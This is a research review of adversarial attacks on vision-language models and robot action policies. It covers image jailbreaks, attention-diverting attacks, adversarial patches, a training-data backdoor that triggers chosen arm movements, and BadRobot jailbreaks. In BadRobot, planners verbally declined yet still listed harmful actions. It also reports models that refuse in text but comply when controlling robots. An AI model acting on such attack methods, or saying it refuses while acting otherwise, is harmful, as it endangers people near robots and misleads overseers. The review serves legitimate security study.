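To see how images change the model's internal state, Liu and colleagues recorded that state at the last input token, just before the model starts to answer. When reduced to two dimensions, the states form clearly separate groups for inputs with and without an image. The plot proves little by itself, because any model that registers images must represent the two kinds of input differently.

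The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. If h(x) is the state for a request x alone and h(x, blank) the state for the same request with a blank image, the shift caused by the image is

d = h(x, blank) − h(x)

Liu and colleagues corrected the states to undo this shift, which reduced the smaller LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers from 61.53% to 3.15% without retraining. This suggests that the shift contributes to the unsafe answers.

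Qi and colleagues' results are weak evidence of the same effect. When their text attack replaced the image entirely, MiniGPT-4 complied with 24.0% of the violent or criminal requests, compared with 50.1% when it saw an ordinary picture and no attack. The adversarial text might account for part of the difference by confusing the model, and the pattern didn't hold for the other three categories.

The shift and the gap in training are hard to separate, and they may be the same failure described at different levels. An image moves the model's internal state into a region where the model has rarely been trained to refuse, and safety training with images fills that gap. The VLGuard results fit both explanations.

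But the shift caused by a blank image can't explain why an optimised image weakens refusal so much more than an ordinary one. Both of Qi and colleagues' conditions included an image, yet compliance with requests to demean a group tripled when the image was optimised. Optimisation might push the state further in the same direction, or it might use a different mechanism. Liu and colleagues didn't test optimised images, so their results don't show which is correct.

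### Attention drawn away from the instructions

An optimised image might also work by drawing attention away from the start of the prompt. A chat model's input begins with a prefix, which usually includes markers showing who is speaking and can contain safety instructions. The attention weights for each token the model generates add up to 1, so more weight on the image leaves less for everything else, including the prefix.

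Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, built a white-box attack based on this idea. The usual attack, which they take from Qi and colleagues, changes the image only to make a harmful answer more likely. Theirs also shifts the answer's attention away from the prefix and towards the image. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, it succeeded 94.4% of the time against the open model Qwen-VL, compared with 68.8% for the usual attack. Attention to the prefix fell by about 80%.

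The new attack's advantage varies with the test. On a benchmark of 5,040 queries, it succeeded 46.85% of the time against LLaVA-1.5, barely more than an older attack called BAP, which succeeded 45.83% of the time. Li and colleagues also claim an advantage when each pixel can change by at most 8/255, with 59.0% for their attack and 45.7% for standard methods. But in their appendix, 45.7% is their own attack's score on one of the four benchmarks they averaged to get 59.0%, so the comparison may be a mistake.

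Li and colleagues tested more directly whether losing attention to the prefix breaks refusal, since a higher success rate alone doesn't show this. They kept the adversarial image but artificially raised the model's attention to the prefix. On 50 AdvBench prompts, the attack's success rate against Qwen-VL dropped from 88% to 26%. They conclude that suppressing attention is necessary for the attack to succeed.

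This is good evidence that attention matters to this attack, but not that it is necessary. The 26% came from the strongest of three settings, which also had side effects on the model's output and made its answers shorter. The weakest setting reduced success only to 76%, and the middle one to 84%. If restored attention were the only cause of the drop, we would expect success to fall more steadily as the setting got stronger. Some of the drop to 26% may be due to the shorter answers.

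A comparison on LLaVA-1.5 is more damaging to the general claim:

| Input | Attention to the prefix | Attention to the image | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 34.2% | 8.9% | n/a |
| Output-only attack | 60.1% | 16.0% | 56.5% |
| Li and colleagues' attack | 6.1% | 80.5% | 75.0% |

The output-only attack worked more than half the time, while attention from the answer to the prefix was nearly twice as high as with a clean image. The same table also lists this change as a 12.9% decrease, which is inconsistent with the other numbers. Either way, an image can break refusal without the large loss of attention that Li and colleagues call "safety blindness". Their attack seems to use an additional route to a jailbreak, one that is more efficient on some models.

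The attack also probably does not literally hide safety instructions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the prefix in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5 consists mainly of role markers, whereas InternVL2, another model they tested, has explicit instructions. The model with the headline result therefore had little written guidance to ignore. They argue that the markers themselves prompt the model to behave like a careful assistant, because safety training used conversations formatted with the same markers. That is plausible, but reduced attention to these markers might also disturb the model in ways unrelated to safety.

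One could separate these possibilities by placing explicit safety rules at different positions in the prompt and checking whether refusal varies with attention to the rules or with attention to the markers. Li and colleagues leave the interaction between explicit instructions and attention to future work.

Of the three explanations, the shift caused by any image is the best supported for ordinary pictures, since a blank image is enough to cause the failure and undoing the shift largely repairs it. Gaps in safety training probably explain why the shift is dangerous. The cause is less clear for optimised images. Attention is part of how at least one attack works, but a white-box attacker can use any weakness that the gradient reveals, so there may be no single mechanism.

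### Newer models and the access an attack needs

These studies can't show how often current VLMs fail. The newest models tested, including InternVL2, Llama 3.2 Vision and three closed models, date from 2024. Bachu and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 Vision, like the LLaVA models, became less safe when it received features from the wrong encoder layer, but an attacker would need control over the system to cause this. The optimised attacks with the highest success rates needed the full model's weights, which are available only for open models. Developers of newer models may also have put more images into safety training, which would make the 2023 figures a poor guide to those models.

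Li and colleagues used Qwen-VL as the surrogate for attacking closed models and tested the resulting images on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main text reports success rates of 52.0%, 39.6% and 54.8%, but the averages in the appendix, which breaks the results down by benchmark, are 17.0%, 29.6% and 34.8%. The highest success rate against GPT-4o on any benchmark in the appendix is 18.6%, so the 52.0% can't come from the same data. The lower figures are safer to use, but even they are hard to interpret without knowing how often the three models would have answered the same requests alongside an ordinary picture.

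The attacker also has to deliver the image almost exactly as optimised. On Qwen-VL, Li and colleagues' attack succeeded 92% of the time with the original file but only 6% after light JPEG compression. Slight random noise left the success rate at 91%, while blurring or resizing the image cut it to 10% or less. An attacker who uploads a file to a chatbot can often meet this condition, but one who holds a printed picture in front of a robot's camera can't, unless they optimise the picture to survive being printed and captured on camera.

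The age of the tested models matters less for robotics than for chatbots, because many robot policies are built on language models from the same period. OpenVLA uses Llama 2, released in 2023, and two other common backbones, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, are from 2024.

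## What safety training means for a model that outputs actions

An adversarial image that jailbreaks a chat model makes it answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. A VLA instead outputs a movement, which can be wrong in several quite different ways, and papers on robot attacks often call all of them "attack success".

### Four outcomes that count as success

At least four outcomes are worth separating:

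- the task fails, for instance because the gripper closes beside the carrot;
- the robot makes a movement that the attacker chose;
- the robot carries out an instruction it should have refused;
- the robot breaks a physical safety limit, for instance by hitting something.

Only carrying out a forbidden instruction is much like a jailbreak. The outcomes also overlap, which makes some trials hard to classify.

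If a printed patch makes a robot open its gripper while handing someone a knife, the task fails, and if the knife lands near a foot, the robot has probably broken a safety limit too. Refusal is irrelevant here because a request to hand over a knife can be reasonable. The drop counts as a movement chosen by the attacker only if the attacker optimised the patch to open the gripper, though a patch meant to cause any error could produce the same video.

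A robot can also carry out a harmless instruction dangerously, for example by knocking a knife off the table while fetching a mug. A paper that records only failure rates would count this trial as a failed attack, because the robot completed its task. Failure rates can also hide large differences in danger. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three policies on tasks that all three failed nearly every time. The policies averaged 2.2, 14.6 and 71.7 safety violations per attempt.

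A robot can also look safe because it is too clumsy to complete a harmful task. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated tasks that need the same motion, one safe and one hazardous, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The software records whether the robot completes the hazard and whether it commits to it by reaching a position where harm is imminent. A robot that goes through the dangerous motion but drops the object still counts as committed. On the socket task, a policy called NORA completed the hazard slightly less often than another, VLA-Adapter (34% of trials against 36%), but committed to it more often (62% against 46%).

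### Whether there is any refusal to bypass

A chat model refuses in words, but the loss in OpenVLA's robot training covers only action tokens. The training data pair instructions with the movements of robots carrying them out, and no step teaches the model to decline a request. The final run went through the data 27 times, whereas language models usually train on theirs once or twice. It is also unclear whether the models OpenVLA was built from refused much. Meta released Llama 2 both as a base model and as a safety-trained chat model, and the OpenVLA paper calls its backbone simply Llama 2.

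The best evidence for the pi-0 family is how the policies behave. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave pi-0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT kitchen tasks from LIBERO with either a harmless or a harmful reason attached. One harmful example was putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The harm was implied, stated as fact or announced outright. Pi-0.5 completed 97.1% of trials with harmless reasons and between 95.4% and 96.6% with harmful ones, however blunt the wording.

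OpenVLA-OFT failed all 560 trials in which the instruction included a reason, whether the reason was harmful or harmless, so these failures are not evidence of refusal. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials when the instruction came alone. Its fine-tuning data contain one fixed sentence per task, so the extra words probably caused the failures.

Chen and colleagues tested the original pi-0 on a real Franka arm, using harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for a baby. After being fine-tuned only on safe tasks, the model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the matching hazardous ones.

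Any screening therefore has to happen outside these policies, and current text filters do it badly. Karne and Balaji tested three filters. Each flagged at least 92% of the blunt requests but at most 6% of those that only implied the harm. Human annotators recognised the harmful intent in 82% of the implied requests.

There is only indirect evidence about how robot training affects the caution a model inherits from its language model. Karne and Balaji trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored almost 1 in the language models and VLMs behind two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0.5. After robot training, the score for implied harm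 fell by 0.27 in OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 in pi-0.5, while the score for blunt requests fell by 0.14 and 0.03, respectively.

These drops are hard to interpret. A classifier that only counted words scored between 0.97 and 1, so the probes on the earlier models may have picked up little more than vocabulary. Both policies were fine-tuned on LIBERO, and that narrow training may have contributed more to the drops than robot training in general. A model can also represent harm accurately without ever refusing a request. A more informative test would be to take a VLM that reliably refuses harmful text requests, train it on robot data, and then repeat the same requests.

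Refusal also seems to depend on the form of the output, even in models that have never been trained on robot data. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, a VLM refused 78.0% of harmful requests when answering questions about images but 9.7% when locating objects in them. Safety fine-tuning raised the refusal rate for locating objects to 96.5%, though this was on the kind of material the fine-tuning had covered. Motor commands resemble chat answers even less than image coordinates do, so I would not expect refusals learned in chat to carry over to them on their own.

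Researchers can train a robot policy to refuse, but they must first decide which movement counts as refusal. Chen and colleagues generated examples in which the arm begins the task, approaches the objects and returns to its home position before anything dangerous happens. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary demonstrations. On the real arm, pi-0's completion rate on hazardous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while its rate on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%.

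This is a large improvement, but the policy may have learned what hazards tend to look like rather than what makes them hazardous. In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from pairs of tasks that look and sound alike. An attacker could try to make a hazardous scene resemble a safe one. Chen and colleagues tested only ordinary scenes, not scenes altered this way.

Refusing at the start may also be easier than stopping halfway. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) finds that several policies no longer complete a prohibited task from the beginning but still complete it when they take over partway through. If the robot is holding a wine bottle, opening the gripper isn't a safe way to stop. The policy needs a response that suits the robot's current position, and training examples that all start from rest don't provide one.

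### Attacks that choose the movement

Because these models refuse so little, an attacker can target a movement directly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) adapted a search method for attacking language models to find tokens that induce specific wrong actions when inserted into the user's instruction.

An attack on a vision-language-action model doesn't need a harmful request. A chat jailbreak has to keep the meaning of the request, because the attacker wants an answer to it. To move OpenVLA's gripper, the attacker only needs the model to output the right seven numbers. The tokens that cause this may mean nothing, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests would have little to detect. Image attacks can avoid such a filter even more easily, since they leave the user's instruction unchanged.

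According to *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), earlier work on attacks that alter a robot's text instructions showed that a prompt applied once, at the start of a trial, can keep working even as the robot receives new images.

It is harder to say how often attacks produce a chosen movement rather than just failure. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-ran eight existing attacks on three policies. They scored four by whether the task failed and four by whether the arm stood still, but none by whether the robot carried out a chosen sequence of movements. They call attacks with that goal largely unexplored, and built a ninth attack, BackdoorVLA, to achieve it.

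The table shows four of the nine, with results averaged over the four LIBERO suites. TMA (targeted manipulation attack) uses a patch, FreezeVLA uses optimised images, and RoboGCG is the text attack by Jones and colleagues. Pi-0-fast is a version of pi-0 that generates action tokens.

| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | Pi-0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMA | The task fails | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |
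| FreezeVLA | The arm stands still | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| RoboGCG | The arm stands still | 79.1% | 6.9% | 0% |
| BackdoorVLA | The robot performs the chosen sequence | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The scoring may also understate how much control some attacks give. TMA is called a targeted attack, but the test records only whether the task failed. The RoboGCG row measures whether the robot stays still, although Jones and colleagues designed the attack to induce specific actions. Freezing is a borderline case because the attacker chooses it, but keeping an arm still takes far less control than making it pick up one object and put it on another.

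BackdoorVLA does achieve that kind of control, but the attacker has to tamper with the training data. Li and colleagues altered 4% of the demonstrations so that a particular object in view and a particular word in the instruction would together set off the chosen sequence. This worked in 58.4% of simulated trials on average. The success rate was 66.7% for policies trained with the word alone as the trigger and 46.2% for those trained with the object alone, so text gave the attacker more control than the image did, at least for this backdoor.

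On a real Franka arm, the backdoored pi-0-fast performed the chosen sequence in 50% of trials with the trigger and completed its normal task only 60% of the time without it. This low baseline casts doubt on another result from the same arm, a 42.5% failure rate with a printed TMA patch. If the policy attacked with the patch was about as unreliable as the backdoored one, it would have failed about 40% of the time without the patch. Li and colleagues warn that failures in such tests may come from the model's own limitations.

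### Training against physical harm

SafeVLA, the best-known attempt to give these policies safety training, deals with accidents, and none of its tasks is one the robot should refuse. A simulated robot has to find an object, pick one up, or do both, and it is penalized whenever it does something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues define five main types of violation: getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in tight corners, hitting obstacles it saw earlier but can no longer see, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects such as a knife on an edge, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

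Ordinary reinforcement learning would maximise the expected reward J_r for completing tasks. Constrained reinforcement learning also sets a limit bᵢ on the expected cost Jᵢ of each type of violation:

maximise J_r(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every i

where π is the policy. To solve this, the training procedure gives each type of violation a price λᵢ and works on

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0: −J_r(θ) + Σ λᵢJᵢ(θ)

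where θ stands for the model's weights. While the policy exceeds a limit, the price of that violation rises, and once it is within the limit, the price can fall again. The designers therefore don't have to guess a suitable penalty in advance. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the changing price also worked better than any fixed penalty that met the same limit.

The SafeVLA policy committed 83.6% fewer violations than a policy trained by reinforcement learning for task success alone, and its success rate was about three percentage points higher on average. But it still averaged about eight violations per attempt, down from 43, in the task that combined finding and picking up.

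Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 20% of the other policy's violations and apply them to the average over many attempts, so a policy can satisfy them and still occasionally cause a serious accident. *VLSA* (2025) criticises such training for making safety a soft objective without enforcing a boundary while the robot is running.

Zhang and colleagues found that the safe behaviour mostly survives changes in colour, lighting and materials. When all three changed at once, violations in the search task rose from 1.9 to 3.2 per attempt. But nobody chose these changes to break the policy, so they are closer to random noise, which barely affected OpenVLA, than to an optimised attack. The test on a physical robot provides even less evidence about manipulated images, because another model first converted the camera images into estimates of the objects' positions.

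It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to a policy like pi-0. In the SafeVLA benchmark, as *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes it, the robot chooses from 20 fixed actions, such as moving forward or raising its arm a little, while pi-0 generates continuous movements.

### Chat models that plan for a robot

Refusal matters more in robots where a chat model makes the plan and a separate controller carries it out. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *BadRobot* (2024), the chat model returns a spoken reply and a list of actions from a fixed set, and the controller executes the list. The attacker talks to the robot as any user would and knows nothing about its internals.

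In some trials, the model apologised and declined in its reply but still put the harmful action in its list of actions. A safety test based only on the reply would have counted these trials as refusals.

One of BadRobot's three attacks exploits this mismatch, another gives the model a role in which it is less restrained, and the third rephrases the request so that the harm is less obvious. With GPT-4-turbo as the planner, 25% of direct harmful requests led to harmful actions, and the attacks raised this to between 65% and 83%. Existing chatbot jailbreaks worked less well than direct requests, succeeding 1% to 14% of the time, because they tended to make the model stop responding as a robot controller. On a real arm, the attacks succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 22.9% for direct requests.

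Models newer than GPT-4-turbo have a similar gap even without an attack. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions. When they saw camera images and directed a simulated robot's grippers themselves, they refused 19%, and six of them refused 18% of 612 trials on a real robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

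Missing information can't explain the whole drop. When Sun and colleagues told the models what the objects were, refusals in robot control stayed at 18%. Transcripts from the real robot suggest several causes. Often the model misidentified the object. In other trials it named the object correctly but didn't work out what would happen. In the 174 runs where a model complied with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these dangers in text. Sometimes a model that had refused in text to stab a doll identified the doll and stabbed it anyway, which is harmless but a clear change in behaviour.

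The exact percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks, since there were only five, each with a single wording. Still, the gap is a reason to be wary of text-only safety tests. Karne and Balaji mention one for robotics, ASIMOV, in which models judge whether a scenario is safe without carrying anything out. A model could score well on such a test and still rarely refuse once it controls an arm.

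The image attacks on VLMs apply most directly to planners of this kind, because these planners read projected visual tokens and have at least some refusals that an attack could remove. BadRobot used spoken attacks, and Sun and colleagues used ordinary camera images, so neither study measures how much a manipulated image would add.

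## Attacks that target the projected visual tokens of robot policies

To calculate an adversarial image, an attacker needs an objective, a number that depends on the pixels and tracks how wrong the model is. In a VLA, the attacker can measure it at the action output, at the projected visual tokens, or by comparing those tokens with the words of the instruction. Calculating the gradient requires the weights of every part of the model between the pixels and the point of measurement. An attacker therefore needs all of OpenVLA for an objective at its output, but only the vision encoders and the projector for one at the projected tokens.

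### Errors measured in the robot's actions

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, measured the error at the output. Their best-known attack, the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA), addresses a weakness of ordinary classifier attacks, which make the correct answer less likely. Against OpenVLA, which divides movements into 256 bins, an ordinary attack may only push the model into the neighbouring bin, changing the movement by less than half a percent of its range.

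UADA aims for the largest possible error instead. For each of the seven numbers in an action, the attacker finds the end of the range that is farther from the correct value, aᵢ. The attacker also calculates the average bin value mᵢ, weighted by the probability the model gives each bin. The patch should then make

Σᵢ (mᵢ − aᵢ)²

as small as possible. If the correct value is 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, for example, the patch pushes the model towards −1. The weighted average changes smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can follow its gradient.

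This attack requires access to all of the model's weights, plus recordings that show the correct action for each image. It produces a patch that works across many frames and tasks. Wang and colleagues used patches that covered 5% of the image and placed them where they didn't hide the objects or the arm. On the four LIBERO versions of OpenVLA, the failure rate averaged 23.5% without a patch, 28.3% with a random-noise patch, and between 99.8% and 100% with UADA patches.

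The ordinary classification attack did just as well, at 99.5% to 99.8%, so these failure rates don't show that UADA's more elaborate objective is better. Wang and colleagues also measured the error in each movement as a share of the largest possible error. When both attacks targeted only the first of the seven numbers, the share was 21.0% for UADA and 14.1% for the ordinary attack. A robot evidently fails even when its movement errors are far below the maximum.

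The two attacks did differ in a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues built patches on the original OpenVLA, using images of real robots, and tried them on the LIBERO versions. On LIBERO-Object, the UADA patch caused 98.8% of trials to fail, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary attack. Both patches had much less effect on LLaRA, a different VLA, raising its failure rate by at most about 15 percentage points at any of four difficulty levels. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that attack objectives defined on the action output overfit the action head of the model used to build the attack.

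Wang and colleagues also ran 100 trials on a real UR10e arm, with tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate, and report a failure rate of about 43% with the UADA patch. According to the supplement to their 2025 conference version, they counted only tasks that the robot completed without the patch, which makes the 43% more informative than a raw failure rate. However, they report no comparison with an ordinary printed picture in the same place. That comparison matters because *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2026 paper on natural-looking patches and one of the few studies to test this, found that an unoptimised patch alone raised OpenVLA's failure rate in simulation from 23.5% to 39.5%.

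### Moving the projected tokens

ADVLA moves the measurement back to the projector's output. Its objective is

L(δ) = 1 − h(x) · h(x + δ) / (|h(x)| |h(x + δ)|)

where h again gives the projected tokens of an image. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed tokens, so increasing L turns the perturbed tokens away from the clean ones. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct action, because the clean image itself supplies the reference.

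Without any perturbation, L is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero, so the attacker would have no direction to follow. ADVLA instead starts from weak random noise and takes a few gradient steps, keeping every pixel within the limit. For each new camera frame, the attacker calculates new clean tokens and starts again.

Zhang and colleagues tested ADVLA on the four LIBERO versions of OpenVLA, with 500 trials per suite. They also tested a version that changes only the 10% of image patches that the vision encoder attends to most. The table shows average failure rates. With unaltered images, the rate was 23.5%.

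| Pixel limit | Gradient steps | Random noise | ADVLA | ADVLA on a tenth of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 24.25% | 39.15% | 39.10% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 25.15% | 90.70% | 91.38% |
| 4/255 | 6 | 25.15% | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 23.93% | 100% | 100% |

The pixel limit and the number of steps both increase between the first two rows, so the table can't separate their effects. The rows therefore don't establish a threshold between 2/255 and 4/255 below which OpenVLA is fairly safe. At 4/255, two extra steps raised the failure rate from 90.7% to 100%. More steps at 2/255 might also have raised the 39.15% failure rate considerably.

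The last column is harder to explain because restricting the changes to a tenth of the pixels made almost no difference, even at 2/255, where the attack was far from its maximum. In the earlier linear example, where every pixel has the same weight, the same restriction would reduce the shift by nine tenths. The squares with the most attention, which mostly show the robot arm, may have much more influence on the tokens than the rest of the image. The result should still be replicated because it is so close to that of the unrestricted attack.

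Another variant weights each pixel's gradient by attention instead of leaving pixels out. It did somewhat better at 2/255, with a failure rate of 47.35%. A third calculates the similarity only for the most-attended tokens and was slightly weaker than plain ADVLA at 2/255 and 4/255.

Zhang and colleagues report the same clean failure rates as Wang and colleagues in all four suites, so they may have reused the published figures rather than measured them again. This hardly matters for an attack that reaches a 100% failure rate, but it means the small gap between clean images and random noise isn't worth interpreting.

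### The cost of an attack on every frame

Zhang and colleagues say their method, ADVLA, is several orders of magnitude faster than UADA. One ADVLA step takes about 0.06 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, while a UADA patch for LIBERO-Spatial took about 15 hours on the same kind of card. These times aren't directly comparable, because the attacker can reuse the finished patch, while the ADVLA time covers only one step on one frame.

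With six steps, ADVLA needs about 0.36 seconds per frame. After 150,000 frames, or about seven hours of robot operation at six frames a second, it has used as much computing time as the patch. ADVLA therefore takes much less computing time for a short attack or a quick robustness test, but a patch is better for disrupting a robot for weeks.

ADVLA may also be too slow for a moving robot. At six frames a second, OpenVLA needs a new image roughly every 0.17 seconds, but even four ADVLA steps take 0.24 seconds. A simulation can be paused while the attacker computes. On a real arm, the perturbed image would arrive late or show a scene that had already changed. OpenVLA-OFT needs new images less often, so an attacker would have more time, but Zhang and colleagues tested only OpenVLA.

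ADVLA also needs digital access to the camera feed, and an attacker with that access could often just replace the frame. Its grey-box assumption is odd too, because anyone who downloads the encoder and projector of a public OpenVLA model also gets the rest of the model. A company could combine a public encoder with a private language model, but if it also fine-tuned the encoder, as the OpenVLA team did, the attacker would no longer have the exact weights. ADVLA's results don't show how much weaker the attack would be if it used the encoder's original public weights.

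### Before or after the projector

Zhang and colleagues did not run the same attack with the similarity measured at the encoder's output, so ADVLA's success doesn't show whether the encoder or the projector is the weak point.

There is some evidence that attacks on VLMs can work without using the projector. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes attacks whose gradients go only through the vision encoder, and reports strong results on several open models with much less computation. This doesn't settle which objective is better, though. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), Pang, Feng and colleagues prefer to target the projected tokens for the sensible reason that these are exactly what the language model receives. In OpenVLA, this choice adds little computation because the projector holds only one percent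 of the weights.

The type of connector might matter more. *VisInject* (2026) tested universal image attacks on VLMs and found that the perturbation did not change BLIP-2's answers but did change those of three other models, which pass visual features on more directly. The paper attributes this to BLIP-2's Q-Former, which may discard the perturbation when it compresses the image. But BLIP-2 differs from the other models in other ways too. MiniGPT-4 also has a Q-Former, and Carlini and colleagues attacked it successfully every time with images optimised through the whole model. A Q-Former may therefore filter out some perturbations without stopping an attacker who takes it into account.

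### Adding the instruction to the objective

An attacker can also try to change how the projected tokens relate to the words of the instruction. Xu, Koh and colleagues combine this with shifting the tokens themselves in their Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), described in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). EDPA's patch is about the same size as Wang and colleagues', and the attack needs only the visual encoder and the instruction's embeddings. Xu, Koh and colleagues count the projection layer as part of the visual encoder, so EDPA measures both objectives at the projected tokens.

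The first objective compares each clean token with all the perturbed ones. Normally the perturbed token from the same place in the image is the closest match. The attacker tries to make that token hard to pick out, either by moving it away from the clean token or by making tokens from other places more similar to the clean token. ADVLA measures only how far the tokens turn from their clean directions, so mixing up places in the image does not add to its score.

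The second objective is the average change in similarity between visual tokens and words:

(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ)|

Here pᵢ is one of N clean visual tokens, p′ᵢ is the same token after the attack, and wⱼ is one of the instruction's M word embeddings. Xu and colleagues describe this as disrupting the alignment between image and instruction. There may be little alignment to disrupt at this stage, because in LLaVA-type VLMs the projected tokens are almost orthogonal to the word embeddings, and the language model makes most of the connection later. The second objective also overlaps with the first, because it can't rise unless the visual tokens move.

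When Xu and colleagues varied the relative weight of the two objectives, OpenVLA failed at every setting and OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate changed little. Pi-0 failed more often as the first objective gained weight. So none of the three models clearly depended on the match with the instruction.

The next table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites. For the last column, Xu and colleagues built the patches on the base model from which the victim was fine-tuned. This is a more realistic case, in which the attacker doesn't have the victim's weights.

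| Model | No patch | Random noise patch | EDPA patch | EDPA patch built on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 75.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Pi-0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 23.9% |

On OpenVLA, EDPA matched attacks that need the whole model. In the same tests, UADA and another attack by Wang and colleagues, which pushes the gripper in the wrong direction, each averaged 97.4%. Against pi-0, a patch built on the base model hurt the robot's performance by less than five percentage points more than random noise did. Needing access only to the encoder is therefore a much easier requirement to meet in theory than in practice, since the attacker may need the particular robot's encoder.

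An attacker who has the right encoder needs less knowledge of the robot's tasks. Xu and colleagues built patches from LIBERO-Spatial images that made OpenVLA fail every trial in the other three suites. They describe the patches' performance as comparable to that of patches built for each suite. This was true for pi-0, but OpenVLA-OFT's average failure rate on those suites was 55.1%, compared with 73.2% for patches built for each suite.

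Xu and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0 held up better than OpenVLA because they also use a wrist camera, but acknowledge that the two models differ from OpenVLA in many other ways, including how they produce actions. Because the wrist camera moves with the arm, the researchers couldn't calculate how one patch would look from both cameras, so they pasted a separate patch into each view. A single printed patch wouldn't have that advantage and might work less well. The researchers also fine-tuned the encoder to defend against these patches.

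### Changing the image and the instruction together

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) let the attacker change the instruction as well. Their VLA-Fool test suite includes attacks on text, images and the match between them. The cross-modal attack uses nearly the same formula as EDPA's second objective, but the words wⱼ can change along with the visual tokens.

OpenVLA's average failure rates were 97.62% on LIBERO-Spatial, 95.56% on LIBERO-Object, 96.67% on LIBERO-Goal and 100% on LIBERO-Long. Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking the match between image and instruction is "sufficient and necessary" to make the robot fail.

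The results don't support this. The table has no clean baseline, and each task ran only five times. Every trial ended after 200 control steps, which may be too few for some of the longer tasks. Wang and colleagues allowed as many steps as the longest recording in the training data. Each average also covers the three suites other than the one named in its row. If that means pairing scenes from one suite with instructions from another, the robot may have had to look for objects that weren't there, in which case it would have failed even without an adversarial perturbation.

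The claim that the mismatch is necessary for failure is easier to reject. UADA makes OpenVLA fail nearly every time, although its objective doesn't include the match, and OpenVLA fails in about a quarter of trials without an attack. To show that the mismatch is sufficient, Yan and colleagues would need a comparison with equally large changes that preserve the match.

The paper also doesn't make clear what the attacker must know. In the text, the objective includes an error in the robot's actions, which would require access to the whole model, but the formula and the later discussion of the results omit that term. In either case, the attacker must control both the camera image and the user's instruction, so it might be simpler to give the robot a different instruction. The test is also poor evidence about the projection layer, since altered words can increase the objective even if the image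 stays the same.

### Patches that look like robot arms

Attacks with different objectives sometimes produce similar patches. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches resembled the joints of a robotic arm, though their objectives involve only actions. Xu and colleagues also saw arm-like patterns in EDPA patches, more clearly on OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT than on pi-0. They suspect that the encoders have overfitted to the arm, which takes up a large part of nearly every training image.

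These comparisons rely on how the patches look to a person. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) examined the vision encoder's features instead and found that an adversarial patch adds strong robot-like features at its location. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that a VLA has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and the patch gives it a false arm.

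If they are right, an objective at the action output may work largely by corrupting the same visual features that ADVLA and EDPA attack directly. That would explain why attacks on OpenVLA lose so little effectiveness when their objective is measured at the tokens instead of the actions. This is hard to confirm because nearly every attack makes OpenVLA fail close to 100% of the time. Smaller patches and tighter pixel limits would give a more useful comparison.

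### Failed tasks and chosen movements

These studies mostly show task failure, one of the four outcomes that papers call success. Wang and colleagues describe erratic movements and an arm that leaves the camera's view, but they don't count collisions or other violations of safety limits. None of the studies tests whether an image makes a robot carry out an instruction it would otherwise refuse.

The best evidence that attackers can choose a robot's movement comes from attacks that target the action output. Wang and colleagues' targeted attack, TMA, makes a particular action token more likely at every step. In one simulated test, they tried to hold the first number of the action at one of four values between −1 and 1. The model's output differed from the target by 0.05 to 0.13 on average. This shows control over movement along one axis, but is far from making the robot carry out a different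 task.

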